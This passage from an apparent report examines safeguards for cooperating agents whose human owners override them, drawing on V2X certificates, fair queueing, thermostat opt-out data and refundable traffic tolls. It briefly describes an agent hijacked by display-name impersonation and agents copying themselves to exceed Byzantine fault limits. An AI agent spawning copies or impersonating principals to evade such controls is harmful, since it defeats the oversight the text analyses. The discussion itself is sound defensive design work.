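It would be better to penalize only false messages, not the announcement itself. Manufacturers could also connect the pedals to the radio, so that pressing the accelerator automatically withdraws the promise and the owner can't easily suppress the message. This wouldn't work for a spoken order or a changed setting, where the software has to send the withdrawal itself.

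For most purposes, the merging car needs to know only that the promise has been withdrawn, since it gains little from learning whether a person, a setting or a fault is responsible. A "promise withdrawn" message sent only to the cars relying on the promise reveals much less than a general flag. Knowing that a human is driving is more useful to a car that has to predict what the other car will do in the next few seconds, such as the next one in a platoon.

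### Identifiers for AI agents

Software agents usually lack credentials as reliable as vehicle certificates. In the live deployment that Shapira and colleagues studied, a stranger gained control of an agent by copying its owner's display name. A signed credential would have exposed the impersonation.

In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the login standards that websites already use, so that an agent carries proof of who it is, which person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. That year Alan Chan and colleagues proposed broader shared infrastructure for agents, including identifiers, ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person, incident reports and methods for undoing an agent's actions.

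Signed records would serve much the same purpose as the vehicle system's certificates and reports. A coding agent could sign "I will not touch the login code until Friday", and its principal could not later deny that the promise came from an authorised agent. If the principal orders the agent to break it, the signed promise and the signed code change together show what happened but, as with cars, not why.

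The main difference is that copying software costs almost nothing. Under the rule n ≥ 3f + 1, a group of ten agents can tolerate three Byzantine members. If one principal's agent starts six copies of itself, that principal controls seven of the 16 members, but the group can tolerate only five. Yang and colleagues argue generally that a claim about what share of malicious members a system can tolerate means little until the system defines who counts as a member and how newly created agents inherit trust.

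Identifiers need to lead back to a principal, because otherwise an owner can replace an excluded agent with a new one within seconds. But a public link to a named person would let any website track everything that person's agents do. The vehicle design suggests a compromise in which agents use different pseudonyms in different places, and separate organisations have to cooperate before anyone can connect the pseudonyms.

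Authority can also get lost between agents. Yang and colleagues warn that even when each exchange is valid, a summary or handover can drop the origin or purpose of a request. An agent at the end of the chain might see a valid signature from the agent before it and not know that a principal three steps back had withdrawn permission.

### Limits that the resource enforces

The internet's early rules for sharing capacity relied on senders' good behaviour. Under the method that Van Jacobson published in 1988, a sender gradually speeds up until the network starts losing its data, then cuts its rate sharply, and repeats. This works well if everyone does it, but a sender that ignores the losses takes the capacity the others give up.

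Suppose ten senders share a link that carries 100 megabits a second, and one always transmits at 95. With a single queue, the other nine keep slowing down until they share the remaining 5.

Fair queueing, which Demers, Keshav and Shenker analysed in 1989, changes how the router queues data instead of how senders behave. The router keeps a separate queue for each sender and serves the queues in turn. If a sender transmits more than its share, the extra data piles up in that sender's queue, and the router discards it.

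| | Greedy sender gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| One shared queue | 95 | about 0.6 |
| One queue per sender | 10 | 10 |
| One queue per sender, greedy sender uses ten identities | 53 | 5.3 |

The router doesn't need to detect an override, judge motives or exclude anyone. A greedy sender still gets its fair share, and an innocent one can't be penalized on a mistaken suspicion. The last row shows the same weak point as with copied agents, which is that the limit has to apply to each principal rather than each identity.

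A similar limit would have saved the fishery in the earlier example. If the software that hands out the fish caps each agent at 10 units a round, an agent whose owner orders it to take 25 will still get only 10. A code repository can likewise reject any change to a file that another agent has reserved.

A fixed limit is a problem for a principal that legitimately needs more, such as a hospital whose agent needs extra computing power in an emergency. The operator can reserve some capacity for such cases, but then has to decide who may use it.

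Roads offer fewer places to put a limit because the shared resource is physical space, which a driver can take by accelerating. A signal on a slip road can control how many cars join a motorway, but if a car's agent has promised a gap to another car, nothing stops the driver from overriding the agent and closing the gap.

### Planning for people who opt out

Electricity companies, by contrast, mostly accept that customers will override the adjustments they make. In a demand-response programme, a household lets the operator adjust its thermostat for a few hours when demand is high. The household can usually change the setting back at any time, although *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) notes that doing so can forfeit the incentive for taking part.

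These programmes show how many principals override a cooperating device in ordinary life, which the driving studies do not. Longer events seem to lead to more overrides. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) reports that in a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour one. In another pilot, described in *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), the rates were 13% in summer and 6% in winter.

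The most detailed figures come from the *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), which covers an Ontario programme with about 139,000 participants. In 2024, between 14% and 33% of participants opted out of each three-hour event, with higher rates on hot days.

That spread is strong evidence that overrides cluster. If 139,000 households each decided independently, with the same 20% chance of overriding at every event, the override rate would typically vary by only about a tenth of a percentage point between events. It varied by 19 points because hot weather reached everybody at once, like the traffic warning in the earlier calculation.

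The programme saved power even when opt-outs clustered. The event on 1 August, at 29.2°C, saved about 101 megawatts, while the one on 15 July, at 22.9°C, saved 60. Air conditioners use more power in hot weather, so there was more to save on 1 August, and the extra opt-outs removed only part of that gain.

Operators plan around opt-outs by enrolling more households than they would need if everyone complied. To save a given amount, an operator needs

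households = target saving / (saving per compliant household × (1 − opt-out rate))

If each compliant household saves 0.75 kW, saving 100 megawatts takes about 155,000 households when 14% opt out. Planning for a bad day, when 33% opt out, raises that to about 199,000 households, or 28% more.

Operators also need to discount optimistic reports. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* warns that ignoring overrides could significantly overestimate the value of such programmes to the grid. In Ontario, Huston and colleagues measured savings at the electricity meter that averaged only 60% of what the service provider had reported, and they advised planners to scale down the provider's figures accordingly. Opt-outs explain only part of the gap, because the provider had also assumed that every air conditioner draws 3.5 kW, and its data missed the fans that people switched on instead.

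Making events less unpleasant should reduce overrides. According to Utility Dive, data from the thermostat maker Resideo show that the average event shortened from nearly three hours in 2021 to less than two and a half in 2024. Other changes can backfire. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of thermostats in 63 Californian homes. In one test period the thermostats received a new setting every hour, and people got up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed all of its adjustments on any test day.

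Bourg and colleagues also found that one brand lets the operator block overrides altogether. They didn't use this feature, and an operator should hesitate to, because someone who is ill in a heatwave may need to override. Californian utilities take the milder step of routinely removing participants who opt out often. This makes the remaining group more reliable, but the published opt-out rates are then lower than they would be among everyone who signed up.

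Spare capacity works for electricity because only the total matters to the grid, so one household can stand in for another. It helps the merging car less, because that car depends on one particular car nearby. The nearest equivalent on the road is to space all the cars further apart.

### A deposit that drivers can lose

An operator can charge for overrides instead of planning around them. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a refundable toll for drivers who receive route advice. The advised route reduces congestion for everyone but may be slower for the driver who takes it.

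The scheme works like this:

1. The driver puts tokens into a digital wallet before setting off.
2. A central planner recommends a route.
3. At each junction, the planner checks whether the driver followed it.
4. If not, the planner deducts some tokens and recommends a new route from there.
5. A driver who follows the advice throughout gets the whole deposit back.

To predict the effect, the researchers assume that the chance of following the advice is

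P = 1/(1 + e^(A − B))

where A is the cost of the advised route and B is the cost of the driver's preferred route. B includes α times the tokens already lost and now at stake, and α measures how much the driver cares about tokens.

Suppose the advised route costs 2 units more than the preferred one. Without a toll, the driver follows the advice 12% of the time. A toll of 1.4 tokens raises that to 90% if α is 3, the value in the simulation, but only to 21% for a stubborn driver with an α of 0.5.

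A real planner has to estimate each driver's chance of complying, and it corrects the estimate at every junction. It then searches for a small deduction that will move the estimate towards a target, which Li and colleagues set at 90%.

In a simulation of 1,000 trips on part of Boston's road network, the average trip took 1,029 seconds, 23.3% less than the 1,343 seconds it took when all drivers chose their own routes. The chance of complying rose from about zero to about 90% after five junctions.

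The toll has been tested only in simulation, under favorable conditions. The planner corrected its estimates against the formula above, in which losing tokens always makes a driver more cooperative. On a real road, its only data would be whether someone turned left or right, and a driver who had lost tokens might get angry and ignore the advice. The model also assumes that automated cars always comply, so it contains no overrides of the kind in the merging example.

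When some drivers never comply, the planner keeps average compliance at 90% by setting a higher target for everyone else. If 5% of drivers never comply, the others have to comply about 95% of the time, and if 10% never do, the others always have to comply. This makes cooperative drivers do more because others do less, although Li and colleagues present it as a way of dealing with fairness.

The toll still allows legitimate overrides, since a driver can always ignore the recommended route and lose some tokens. Somebody rushing to a hospital should be able to claim them back afterwards. A toll is reasonable for route choice, where ignoring the advice only adds to congestion, but a driver should not be able to buy the right to close a gap on a car that is already moving into it.

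### When most of the excluded are innocent

Every safeguard that penalises or excludes agents depends on identifying the right ones. Suppose an ecosystem has 1,000 agents and principals have overridden 2% of them. A detector catches 95% of the overridden agents and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 overridden agents | 19 | 1 |
| 980 other agents | about 29 | about 951 |

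About 60% of the agents the detector flags have done nothing wrong, even though the detector sounds accurate. There are so many innocent agents that a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are overrides to find. For 90% of flagged agents to be genuine cases, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of innocent agents.

Running the check every day makes this worse. If its errors are independent, about 60% of the agents whose principals never override them will get at least one false flag within 30 days. Some of the 19 correct flags will also be for principals who overrode their agents to avoid an accident, not to defect.

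A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. With the same error rates, it would confirm 18 of the 19 overridden agents and only about one of the 29 others. But two checks often share a cause of error. A car with worn brakes responds slowly every time, so a second detector based on slow responses will flag it again. TCAS similarly has trouble distinguishing an aircraft that is slow to respond from one that is not complying. Waiting for reports from different witnesses is safer, but it adds to the delay.

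An excluded agent therefore needs a way to appeal. Brecht and colleagues' design had no way to undo a revocation, and a car could return only by going through the whole enrolment process again. 5GAA lists gentler routes back:

- automatic return after a set time;
- a remote check that the device works correctly;
- an inspection by a technician;
- replacement of faulty parts, followed by a check.

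Automatic return seems a sensible default after a single suspected breach, with inspections reserved for repeated ones. The principal should be able to see the signed messages that led to the flag, because they can't contest it otherwise.

Some false exclusions are easy to correct. *Optimized Certificate Revocation List Distribution for Secure V2X Communications* (2017) describes a compressed revocation list that is quicker to send but matches some legitimate certificates by chance. Each car checks its own certificate against the list and switches to a spare if it finds a match. An agent flagged for its behaviour can't do this, because it can't tell in advance what the detector will mistake for a breach.

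Exclusion can also endanger the agents it is meant to protect. If cars ignore everything a revoked car transmits, they miss its braking warnings and need to follow it at a much greater distance. It is safer to restrict the flagged car to a fallback mode, in which it still sends and receives safety messages but can't lead a platoon or ask other cars to open gaps. Other cars should treat its messages with caution and never follow more closely because of them. Similarly, a flagged coding agent could still read files and propose changes, with a person approving each change.

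### Matching the safeguard to the harm

| Safeguard | Speed | Cost to compliant agents | Room for legitimate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Immediate check, but only of who sent the message | Computing time and the work of managing certificates | Full |
| "Promise withdrawn" signal | About 0.1 s | Some loss of privacy | Full |
| Reports and revocation | Up to a week or more | Wrongful exclusion | Depends on appeals |
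| Limits enforced by the resource | Immediate | Little, unless they need more than their share | None beyond the share, unless the operator keeps a reserve |
| Spare capacity | Already in place | Lower efficiency or more members to pay | Full, up to the planned rate |
| Refundable toll | Next junction | A temporary deposit, and extra compliance to make up for stubborn drivers | Full, at a price |

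Limits enforced by the resource itself are the best starting point for a code repository, a computing budget or a simulated fishery, because they work immediately and don't require anyone to prove a breach. Signed promises can then settle the remaining disputes, and spare capacity can handle the extra demand on busy days.

On the motorway, the withdrawal signal is the only safeguard in the table that can give the merging car new information before the gap closes. If the owner has disabled the signal, the merging car has only its own sensors and whatever extra room the protocol made it keep before it began to move over.
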